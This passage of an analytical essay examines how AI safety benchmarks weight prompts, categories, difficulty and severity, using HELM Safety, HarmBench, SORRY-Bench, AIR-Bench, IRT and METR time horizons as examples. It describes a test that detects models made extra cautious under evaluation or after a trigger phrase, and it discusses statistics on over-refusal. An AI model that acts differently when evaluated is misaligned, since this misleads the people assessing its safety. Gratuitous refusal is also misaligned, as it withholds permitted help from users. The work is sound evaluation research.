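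The comparison includes 16 methods for text. One makes the request directly. Seven others search for a string of characters that defeats the safeguards when added to the request, and three of these are versions of one method, GCG. If each method counts once, these seven have 44 percent of the weight and the direct request has 6 percent. A developer worried about determined attackers may want something like that mix, but someone who wants to know what happens when ordinary users ask for harmful things would put nearly all the weight on direct requests.

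The choice of weights can change how models rank. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, scored nine models on direct HarmBench requests and on requests with GCG attack strings attached, using a scale on which 1 is safest. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.898 on direct requests and 0.602 on attacked ones, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.849 and 0.765. The two models tie when attacked requests have 0.049/(0.049 + 0.163), or about 23 percent, of the total weight, and GPT-4o mini ranks as safer above that.

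### HELM Safety's average of five datasets

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses HarmBench requests directly and combines the result with scores on four other datasets. BBQ has multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short, obviously harmful requests. The prompts in AnthropicRedTeam come from conversations in which people tried to get a model to give harmful answers. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The harmless prompts test for over-refusal, which is refusing a request only because it looks harmful.

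Kaiyom and colleagues put each dataset's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the mean of the five, so each dataset counts for 20 percent of the total whatever its size. Version 1.17.0, which Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited in June 2026 (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026), still used this method.

Pooling the items instead would have given two of the five datasets almost all the weight, which is a good reason not to do it. At launch, Kaiyom and colleagues listed 58,492 questions for BBQ, 38,961 attacks for AnthropicRedTeam and fewer than 900 prompts for the other three datasets together. In a pooled average, BBQ would have had about 59 percent of the weight, AnthropicRedTeam about 40 percent and HarmBench a third of one percent.

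But weighting datasets equally gives individual prompts very unequal weights. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 100 items in version 1.17.0, and its *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995. One SimpleSafetyTests prompt therefore has 0.2 percent of the total weight, as much as four HarmBench prompts or about ten from AnthropicRedTeam. This ten-to-one ratio comes only from the sizes of the datasets, although perhaps a failure on a blunt, obviously harmful request should count for more, since it suggests that the safeguards are very weak.

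The average is also hard to interpret because it estimates the expected score on an item drawn by first picking one of the five datasets at random, and no deployed system receives requests that way. A fifth of the score measures accuracy on questions about social bias, and part of another fifth measures helpfulness on harmless prompts. A model's average could rise if it refused fewer harmless requests, even if it also became somewhat more willing to help with cybercrime.

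Particular harms carry little weight after two rounds of averaging. Chemical and biological requests make up 14 percent of HarmBench, so they account for 2.8 percent of the HELM Safety score through that dataset. A model that complied with all 56 of these requests and scored perfectly on everything else would average 0.972. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists a score of 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in results from October 2025.

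### Why HarmBench does most of the separating

Although the five datasets have equal nominal weights, the differences between models come mostly from HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues examined results for 81 models on the four datasets that contain harmful requests. They counted a response as a pass only if both of HELM's automatic judges gave it the best possible rating. Even so, mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, which Stewart and colleagues consider saturated. The mean pass rate on HarmBench was 0.67.

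The table gives the effective weights, calculated by applying the covariance formula from the previous section to the rounded scores that Future of Life Institute lists for six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4.

| Dataset | Nominal weight | Lowest and highest score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 0.40 to 0.98 | 82% |
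| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 9% |
| BBQ | 20% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 5% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 0.96 to 1.00 | 4% |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.95 to 0.99 | under 1% |

The overall average ranks the six models in the same order as HarmBench alone, except that it swaps Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are one point apart on HarmBench. XSTest has almost no effect on the ranking, so a reader comparing these models by their HELM Safety averages would learn very little about over-refusal.

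The mix of prompts within HarmBench therefore affects the HELM Safety average more than the nominal figures imply. If the copyright prompts contribute to the differences between models in proportion to their number, they account for about 20 percent of the variation in that average, four times their nominal 5 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because copyright results don't closely follow results in the other categories. Stewart and colleagues attribute this mismatch to memorisation, and they conclude from a statistical analysis that HarmBench as a whole measures more than one tendency.

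HarmBench may not play this role for much longer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* already marks the dataset as saturated. That label seems premature for a group of models with a mean pass rate of 0.67, but it is nearly right at the top of the leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 0.98. When leading models all score about that well, differences in their averages will come from gaps of a point or two on the other datasets.

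### Benchmarks that balance their categories

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tried to avoid accidental weights by giving every category the same number of prompts. They sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 fine categories and found large imbalances. Self-harm, for instance, had nearly three times fewer prompts than common categories such as fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. They then collected and wrote requests until each category had ten, 440 in total, so averaging over prompts gives the same result as averaging over categories. They justify the balance by arguing that failures in the neglected categories can have consequences as severe as failures in the common ones.

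When categories have equal weights, the score depends on how finely they are divided. Xie and colleagues replaced "illegal activities", a single category in several earlier datasets, with narrower ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes, and gave each the same weight as every other category. Splitting one of K equally weighted categories into m parts raises its combined weight from 1/K to m/(K + m − 1).

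This is enough to reverse a ranking. Model A from the earlier example fails on 5 percent of fraud requests and 50 percent of self-harm requests, and model B fails on 10 percent and 40 percent. Suppose each model's failure rate is the same for every kind of fraud.

| Categories | Model A | Model B | Safer on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud; self-harm | 27.5% | 25% | B |
| Two kinds of fraud; self-harm | 20% | 20% | Tie |
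| Three kinds of fraud; self-harm | 16.25% | 17.5% | A |

The benchmark maker has divided fraud into, say, identity theft, investment scams and tax fraud, which reduces the weight on self-harm from a half to a quarter even though neither model has changed its behaviour. Anyone who argues for weighting categories equally must therefore also argue that the categories are the right size.

SORRY-Bench groups its 44 categories into four domains of unequal size. Hate speech and assistance with crimes together contain 24 categories, while potentially unqualified advice, such as legal advice, contains five. Unqualified advice therefore makes up 11 percent of the score, but would make up 25 percent if the four domains counted equally. Most models readily give legal advice, so most would look less safe if the domains had equal weights.

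Xie and colleagues also rewrote all 440 prompts in 20 other ways, including slang, persuasive appeals, simple ciphers and other languages, and they report the results of each version separately. An evaluator who instead averaged the original and the 20 rewritten versions equally would introduce a new set of weights, which can change which model looks safer. On the original prompts, GPT-4o complied 30 percent of the time and Llama 3 70B 35 percent. Averaged over all 21 versions, Llama 3 70B complied about two percentage points less often than GPT-4o. The order changes because of the four versions written in code or cipher. Llama 3 70B complied with almost none of those, and the benchmark counts a nonsensical or confused reply as a refusal. Without those four versions, GPT-4o complied less often by two or three points.

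### The nested averages of AIR-Bench 2024

The dependence on categories is easiest to see in a benchmark with several levels of them. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The taxonomy has four broad categories, which divide into 16, then 45, then 314 narrower ones. Each of the 314 has between five and ten basic prompts, and each basic prompt has two further versions, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to an authority. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts in total, about 18 for each of the narrowest categories.

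An evaluator can give equal weight to the categories at any of the taxonomy's four levels. The broad category for legal and rights-related risks contains 145 of the 314 narrowest categories, partly because the taxonomy has separate discrimination categories for many personal characteristics, but only eight of the 45 categories at a broader level. Its weight therefore ranges from 18 to 46 percent, depending on which level is used.

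| Level with equal weights | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 categories | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 16 categories | 12.5% | 31.25% | 31.25% | 25% |
| 45 categories | 13.3% | 37.8% | 31.1% | 17.8% |
| 314 categories | 12.1% | 25.2% | 16.6% | 46.2% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives averages for eight models that match an equal mean of the four broad categories. GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90, where higher means that the model refused more of the risky requests. With the same category scores but the weights in any of the other three rows, the lead shrinks to less than 0.005, which is too small to show which model is ahead when scores are rounded to two decimals. GPT-5's lead comes entirely from system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 against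 0.81, and this category has twice as much weight in the first row as in the others. The score of the open model GLM-4.5-Air changes more, from 0.55 in the first row to 0.61 in the last, because it does badly on system and operational risks and best on legal ones.

Each row gives equal weight to every category at one level of the taxonomy, and the taxonomy provides no reason to prefer one level to another. A plain average over the 5,694 prompts would be close to the last row but not identical, because a narrow category can have from about 15 to 30 prompts.

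### Arguments for and against equal weights

Equal weights have advantages. Anyone can recompute the score from a count of failures. The benchmark maker does not have to defend claims that reasonable people would dispute, such as that one useful answer about nerve agents is as bad as fifty scam emails. A fixed rule of equal weights also gives developers less freedom to choose weights that raise their own model's score.

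Weighting every prompt equally also gives the most precise average when results are independent and equally variable. HarmBench's effective sample size is then its full 400 prompts. Weighting its seven categories equally would reduce that to about 308 by Kish's formula, because the 22 prompts on general harm would together count as much as the 100 on copyright. The standard error would be about 14 percent larger, a modest increase for anyone who has a reason to prefer the category average.

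Counting every failure equally is itself a value judgement. An evaluator who counts a scam email and an answer about nerve agents as one failure each is treating them as equally bad, even if the evaluator declines to compare them. In SORRY-Bench, requests for legal advice and requests for help with crimes against children each make up one forty-fourth of the score. Xie and colleagues note that some people find it acceptable for a model to give legal advice. They recommend that users of the benchmark select the categories that concern them and disregard those they consider permissible, which replaces the equal weights with the users' own.

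Transparency is also less of an advantage than it seems. The formula for HELM Safety fits in one sentence, but it does not show that HarmBench produced 82 percent of the variation among the six models above, or that a quarter of HarmBench concerns copyright. To learn these facts, a reader needs the results for each dataset and the number of prompts in each category.

Equal weights are still a reasonable default for an evaluator who doesn't know which categories matter more. That evaluator should be just as unsure whether to give equal weight to prompts, categories or datasets, and can calculate the score each way. If the models rank in the same order each time, the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking, though other weights still might. If the order changes, as it did for models A and B, the evaluator needs an outside reason to choose one unit over another.

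A law can supply a weighting. Zeng and colleagues selected the 11 of their 45 categories that correspond to "high-risk" or "unacceptable" uses under the European Union's AI Act. The best Claude 3 model refused 89 percent of requests on the whole benchmark, but the Claude 3 family averaged about 71 percent on those 11 categories.

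## What does weighting by difficulty measure?

Equal weights give a model as much credit for refusing a request that nearly every model refuses as for refusing one that most models answer. On a benchmark close to saturation, easy requests make up most of the average, so an evaluator may want harder ones to count for more. The evaluator can increase each item's weight with its failure rate, or use item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing that infer an underlying level of safety from the pattern of passes and failures. Both approaches account for difficulty, but IRT does not base its weights on it.

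### Weights that grow with the failure rate

The simplest rule makes an item's weight proportional to pᵢ, the share of some reference group of models that fail it:

wᵢ = pᵢ/Σpⱼ.

An item that 80 percent of the group fails then counts forty times as much as one that 2 percent fails. The score estimates the failure rate on requests drawn with probability proportional to their difficulty. That mix of requests might suit a developer who expects attackers to seek out requests that usually work, but it doesn't resemble what the bank or the helpline receives.

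Suppose models A and B from the earlier example form the reference group, and all prompts within a category are equally difficult. The average failure rate is 7.5 percent on the 80 fraud prompts and 45 percent on the 20 self-harm prompts. Weighting each prompt by its failure rate gives self-harm (20 × 45)/(80 × 7.5 + 20 × 45), or 60 percent, of the total weight. A's weighted failure rate is then 32 percent and B's is 28 percent, so B ranks as safer, although A ranks as safer under the ordinary mean.

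Adding a third model that fails on 45 percent of fraud prompts and none of the self-harm prompts changes the averages to 20 and 30 percent. Self-harm's weight drops to 27 percent, and A is ahead again, by 17.3 to 18.2 percent, although neither A nor B has changed. A benchmark maker can prevent this by freezing the reference group, but frozen weights describe what was difficult for the models of one year. They also give no weight to items that the whole group passed, so a later model could fail every such item without affecting its score.

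### How item response theory weights items

Researchers who apply IRT to safety benchmarks usually start from the two-parameter formula

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

P is the probability that a model responds safely to an item, and σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's latent safety level, which is inferred rather than observed. The item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. A model whose θ equals b responds safely half the time, and the discrimination sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. A model whose θ is one unit above b responds safely 88 percent of the time if a is 2 and 62 percent if a is 0.5.

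Software estimates a and b for every item from a table of which models passed which items, and then estimates each model's θ. Write sⱼ = 1 if the model responded safely to item j and 0 if it did not. The most likely value of θ solves

Σ aⱼsⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ).

The right-hand side rises with θ, so among models that answered the same items, the one with the larger sum on the left ranks as safer. That sum counts safe responses and weights each by its item's discrimination, not its difficulty. Three invented items show the effect.

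| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | θ of a model that fails only this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 0.5 | 1.91 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Each of the three models passes two of the three items, so they tie on the ordinary mean. IRT ranks the model that fails the easy item as the safest, because that item has only a quarter of the hard item's weight. If the easy item had a discrimination of 2 and the hard item 0.5, the order would reverse, and failing the easy item would lower θ to −0.92. If all three discriminations were equal, as in the Rasch model, a simpler version of IRT, the three models would tie again.

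The weights are estimates, and often rough ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. But when they fitted the formula to half of their models, the 25 items that appeared most discriminating on the benchmark AdvBench kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other half. Assuming that extreme values are unlikely raised this to 68 percent. Most of the study's statistical tests favour unequal discriminations, but one criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters favours equal ones on seven of the eight benchmarks. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that a one-dimensional fit with equal discriminations predicted unseen responses better than the two-parameter version.

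When all items are included, the IRT ranking is usually close to the ordinary one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) compared the two on six benchmarks and found rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00.

### A position on a scale

The number θ has no natural unit. Analysts usually fix the scale by assuming that safety levels follow a standard normal distribution, so that 0 is roughly the average of the models in the sample and 1 is one standard deviation safer. Refitting with a newer and safer group could therefore lower a model's θ even if its behaviour stayed the same. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the item parameters also depend on the group of models and are not intrinsic to the items.

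Weighting by difficulty therefore estimates a model's position on a scale that the chosen items and models define. The formula does not include how bad each failure would be or how often each request occurs, so θ measures neither expected harm nor the expected number of failures in use. The bank could convert θ into a failure rate by calculating 1 − P for each item and averaging over its own mix of requests, but that average would again require the bank's own weights.

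The scale also separates models whose ordinary scores are close together. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined had safety scores above 0.95, while their values of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999, equivalent to 43 failures and one failure on a thousand items, could be nearly five units apart on θ.

This extra resolution may help a developer choose between two very safe models, but the scale stretches most where there is least evidence. The usual measure of how much an item reveals about θ is its Fisher information,

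I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. Six units above an item's difficulty, with a equal to 1, the information is about a hundredth of its maximum. A value of θ near 6 rests on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Describing each model with a single θ also assumes that, if every discrimination is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to respond safely to every item. No change of weights could then reverse the expected order of two models. Models A and B violate this assumption, because A is safer on fraud and B is safer on self-harm. Testing whether one dimension is enough therefore also tests whether weights can affect rankings.

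### One dimension or several?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 language models on eight benchmarks containing 5,255 items. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave eight values of θ per model. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find a smaller number of underlying scores that would explain the correlations among these values. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent.

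| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, so models score well by answering its requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard scores. A model can therefore score higher on the first factor by refusing more requests of every kind. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01).

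A combined score is unstable when models that do well on one part tend to do badly on another. For an ordinary average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the ranking from 25 well-chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed version measures strictness better, but it counts every refusal of a harmless request as a success.

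The evidence that a single factor is inadequate is stronger than the evidence for how many factors there are or what they mean. Some of the study's criteria favour two factors and others three, so the study firmly supports only the conclusion that there are at least two. The factors also coincide with the types of scorer. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the first group, and only the two in the last group rely on matching phrases. Differences between scorers could therefore explain part of the separation. That would be unsurprising, since scoring rules alone changed the results substantially in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison.

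A similar result appears within a single benchmark, HarmBench, where differences between scorers cannot explain it because the same two judges rate every response. Stewart and colleagues took HELM's HarmBench results for 81 models, hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure is log-loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that a statistical model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

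The best one-dimensional fit had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a fit with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests. The typical probability given to the true outcome rose from roughly 72 to 77 percent. The three-dimensional fit did better on all five random divisions of the data.

The copyright dimension was the most distinct, with a correlation of 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones, compared with 0.79 between those two. Removing the copyright items reduced the advantage of extra dimensions but did not eliminate it. On the remaining items, the log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two.

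A single θ can also hide differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models by overall θ and found that matched models still passed 13 of the 398 items at different rates. When they matched models separately within each of the three types of request, only one such item remained. This suggests that models with the same overall θ had different strengths across the types of request, although separate matching can also hide real differences between developers.

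These results matter for weighting because IRT weights still depend on a benchmark's accidental mix of prompts. In a one-dimensional fit, an item gets a high discrimination when its results agree with those of the other items. The most common kind of prompt therefore has the most influence on the scale, and an unusual kind loses influence. Near-copies of a prompt agree with one another especially well, which can inflate their discriminations, because the formula assumes that responses to different items are independent once θ is known. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on a capability leaderboard with more than 4,000 entries and found remaining dependence between items under every structure they tried. Many of the entries were variants of a few base models, which also biases the fitted structure toward those families.

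### Comparable scores and shorter tests

IRT is most useful in practice when models answer different items. Suppose one model passes half of a set of items with difficulty 1 and another passes half of a set with difficulty −1. Both have a raw score of 50 percent, but their θ values are 1 and −1 because the difficulties put the two sets on a common scale. A benchmark maker could replace leaked prompts with new ones and still compare old and new results, if enough models had answered both the old and new prompts to link the sets.

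The same property lets an evaluator choose items during the test. In adaptive testing, a program selects the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of θ, runs the model on it, updates the estimate and repeats. The program favours items with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the model's level.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items could replace HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, a reduction of 97 to 99 percent. Rankings from these short tests correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94, and their estimates of the full scores had errors 18 to 34 percent smaller than those from ten random items. On AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.91 using six of the 5,694 prompts, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts.

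Random selection compares better with adaptive selection when more items are used. With 50 items, it estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested. Spagliardi and colleagues found no advantage for adaptive selection on HarmBench even with 17 items. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random items were enough for a correlation of 0.90, which adaptive selection had not reached with 3,000. Much of the reduction in items therefore comes from redundancy in the benchmarks rather than from adaptive selection.

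A shorter test of this kind reproduces the original ranking, including any faults in it. It also covers fewer categories. Six prompts from AIR-Bench can cover at most six of its 314 narrowest categories, so they can't reveal a model's failures in the other 308. Such a test may be acceptable for comparing successive versions of a model during training, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a particular dangerous behaviour before release.

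### Blunt requests and elaborate attacks

Suppose one model explains how to poison a relative when a user asks outright, while another does so only when the request is written in verse with a specially optimised string of characters attached. Weights that increase with an item's failure rate across models penalise the second model more, because most models refuse the direct request and many comply with the elaborate one. But the direct request may be the more important item for ordinary use, since any user can make it and few will ever make the elaborate one.

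IRT does not reliably correct this, as the three-item example showed with the model that failed the easy item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items on which every model had the same result, because these items cannot distinguish the models. This is reasonable when fitting a scale, but a pre-release check still needs the blunt requests that every earlier model refused.

An evaluator can, however, use IRT to spot unusual patterns of failure. Person-fit statistics compare a model's responses with those that its θ predicts, and a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones fits poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The statistic flagged 90 percent of runs when the extra caution applied only to a model's weakest category, and 97 percent when it applied only after a trigger phrase.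 The threshold also flagged 10 percent of genuine models. When the caution applied to every item, the statistic flagged only 35 percent of runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like a safer one.

A high failure rate can have several causes, and not all of them justify extra weight. Most models answer SORRY-Bench's requests for legal advice, so these items count as difficult, although many people see no harm in answering them. Weighting by failure rate may therefore put the most weight on the items whose harmfulness people most dispute. A strict scorer can also make an item count as difficult.

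Difficulty has a more useful meaning when it reflects an attacker's effort. If harder items are those on which attackers spent more hours or more attempts, θ can indicate how much effort it takes to make a model's safeguards fail half the time. This reading requires a separate measurement of effort, which can't be inferred from failure rates alone. The effort can also change while the item stays the same. An attack that took an expert a month to develop takes the next person almost no effort once it is public, even though it is just as hard for models to resist. Since attackers can choose their method, a developer may care more about the working attack that takes the least effort than about an average over attacks.

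Difficulty is reversed on tests of dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio, one of the benchmarks in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. An item is therefore "difficult" when many models know the answer, and a model that knows little gets a high θ.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR's time horizon summarises capability by difficulty, and people often cite it in debates about AI risk. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's formula is

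P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where P is now the probability of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the one in IRT, but the difficulty comes mainly from timing people rather than from the failures of other models. This gives the result a unit that readers can understand.

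In March, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks in 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each. METR fits the curve with the square-root weights described earlier, so a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a family with only one task.

The time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI systems unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The study's curves, which allow for this flat region, predicted success on unseen task families better than the baseline did, whether the comparison weighted tasks equally, weighted families equally or used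 METR's weighting rule.

METR tested how far other reasonable choices would change the results.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5 to 10 percent, but 40 percent lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
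| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30 percent lower for leading models, with anything from 0 to 60 percent possible |

The 40 percent drop, from about 12 hours to just over 7, came almost entirely from the loss of a few research-engineering tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR changed all of this model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on these tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length.

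Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. When METR (2026) updated its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the new figure was within the old confidence interval.

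METR released the current version of its time horizon plot on November 20, 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A time horizon for automatically scored software tasks describes a different population of tasks from one that includes research judgement.

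The 50 percent threshold is also a choice. In the original results, the 80 percent horizon was about five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 20 percent horizon is about five times longer. An employer who needs dependable work would look at the 80 percent horizon. Someone worried about misuse might look at the 20 percent horizon, since an attacker who can recognise success and easily retry does not need a reliable system. Neither horizon measures how much damage the completed tasks could do.

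## What does weighting by severity of harm measure?

Ordinary failure rates and difficulty weights both ignore what happens after a failure. To take the consequences into account, an evaluator can give each item a severity sᵢ, a number for how bad a failure on it would be, and calculate the severity-weighted failure rate:

S = Σ sᵢxᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

When items are weighted by severity of harm, each item's weight is its share of the total severity. The score estimates the expected harm if every situation on the list occurred equally often, as a fraction of the harm the model would do if it failed every time. A score of 20 percent can come from many minor failures or a few severe ones.

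Suppose a failure on a self-harm request is r times as bad as a failure on a fraud request. With 80 fraud prompts and 20 self-harm prompts, self-harm gets 20r/(80 + 20r) of the weight. Models A and B from the earlier example tie when self-harm has a third of the weight, which happens when r is 2. Both then score 20 percent. If r is 10, A scores 37.1 percent and B 31.4 percent, so B ranks as safer. For any two categories that favour different models, the break-even severity ratio is

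r* = n₁d₁/(n₂|d₂|),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts and d₁ and d₂ the gaps between the models. An evaluator who is confident that a self-harm failure is more than twice as bad can choose B without settling on an exact ratio. The answer does depend on the condition that the listed situations occur equally often. At the bank, where fraud requests outnumber self-harm requests by 99 to 1, r would have to exceed 49.5 before B became the better choice.

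### Why a scale from 1 to 5 is not enough

Many evaluators grade severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a scale is usually ordinal, so the grades only rank failures by how harmful they are. Using the grades as weights requires a ratio scale, on which a 4 is twice as bad as a 2, because the formula counts one failure of severity 4 as much as two failures of severity 2.

The next table compares two models on the same items. Model F fails one item, at severity level 5, and model G fails three, all at level 2. Each row uses a different set of weights for the five levels.

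| Severities of the five levels | Total for F | Total for G | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 6 | F |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | G |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10,000 | 30 | G |

The first two rows have equal steps and differ only in where the numbering starts, but they give different rankings of the models. Subtracting 1 from every level lowers a model's total by 1 for each failure, which helps the model with more failures. Equal steps are therefore enough to determine the ranking only when both models fail equally often.

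Sometimes the order of the levels settles the comparison without any ratios. Let N_l be the number of a model's failures at level l or above, and s_l the severity of that level, with s₀ = 0. The total harm is

Σ (s_l − s_{l−1}) N_l.

If one model has no more failures than the other at or above each severity level, its total cannot be higher, whatever positive weights the evaluator chooses, as long as they increase with severity. Neither F nor G meets this condition, because F has more failures at level 5 and G has more at level 2 and above.

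Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity. Of those, only 14 give a principled justification for the distinctions, based on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 use their authors' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. Even the 14 may not have a defensible ratio scale, since a usage policy can rank harms without specifying how much worse one is than another.

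Yu and colleagues address the problem in a small benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. They use expert judgement to convert levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 of a clinical scale to severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counts ten times as much as level 1, rather than three times.

Some harms can be measured in dollars, which already form a ratio scale. In a rough estimate of the legal cost of copyright failures, Yu and colleagues use damages of about $31,600 per case, an average on a logarithmic scale. Two standard deviations above that is about $2.9 million. Estimating expected harm requires the ordinary mean, which rare large awards can raise well above the typical award. If damages follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary mean is about $400,000, or 13 times the figure used. A severity in dollars can therefore be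 far too low if it describes a typical failure instead of the average harm per failure.

### Ratios chosen for a stable ranking

The medical benchmark NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors explicit weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from 100 cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants with changed details. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively, and ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean that taking it could.

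The physicians' ratings determine which errors are severe, but not the ratios between the weights. Wu and colleagues searched a grid of possible weights and checked how well the model ranking under each set agreed with the rankings under neighbouring sets. They then chose the lowest weights for which Kendall's tau reached 0.95. By the formula given earlier, a tau of 0.95 means that two rankings put about 97.5 percent of model pairs in the same order.

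This criterion supports the limited claim that a reader who prefers slightly different weights will get nearly the same ranking. Others can also repeat the procedure, so the benchmark's makers have less freedom to pick weights that favour a particular model. But it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. If ordering the models by number of errors gave the same result at every level of severity, any weights that increase with severity, however absurd, would produce a perfectly stable ranking.

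Very large weights can also be stable, because once severe errors dominate the score, increasing their weight further has almost no effect. If the grid is evenly spaced, moving from 24 to 25 changes the weight by 4 percent, while moving from 3 to 4 changes it by 33 percent. The search would then tend to find stability at high weights for reasons unrelated to medicine, although choosing the lowest passing weights limits this tendency.

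NOHARM's main score is also not a failure rate. It is an F1 score, which combines how many of a system's recommendations are appropriate with how many of the appropriate actions it recommends. Leaving aside actions that the physicians rated as uncertain, let T be the total weight of the appropriate actions that a system recommends, M the weight of those it misses, and I the weight of its inappropriate recommendations. Then

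F1 = 2T/(2T + M + I).

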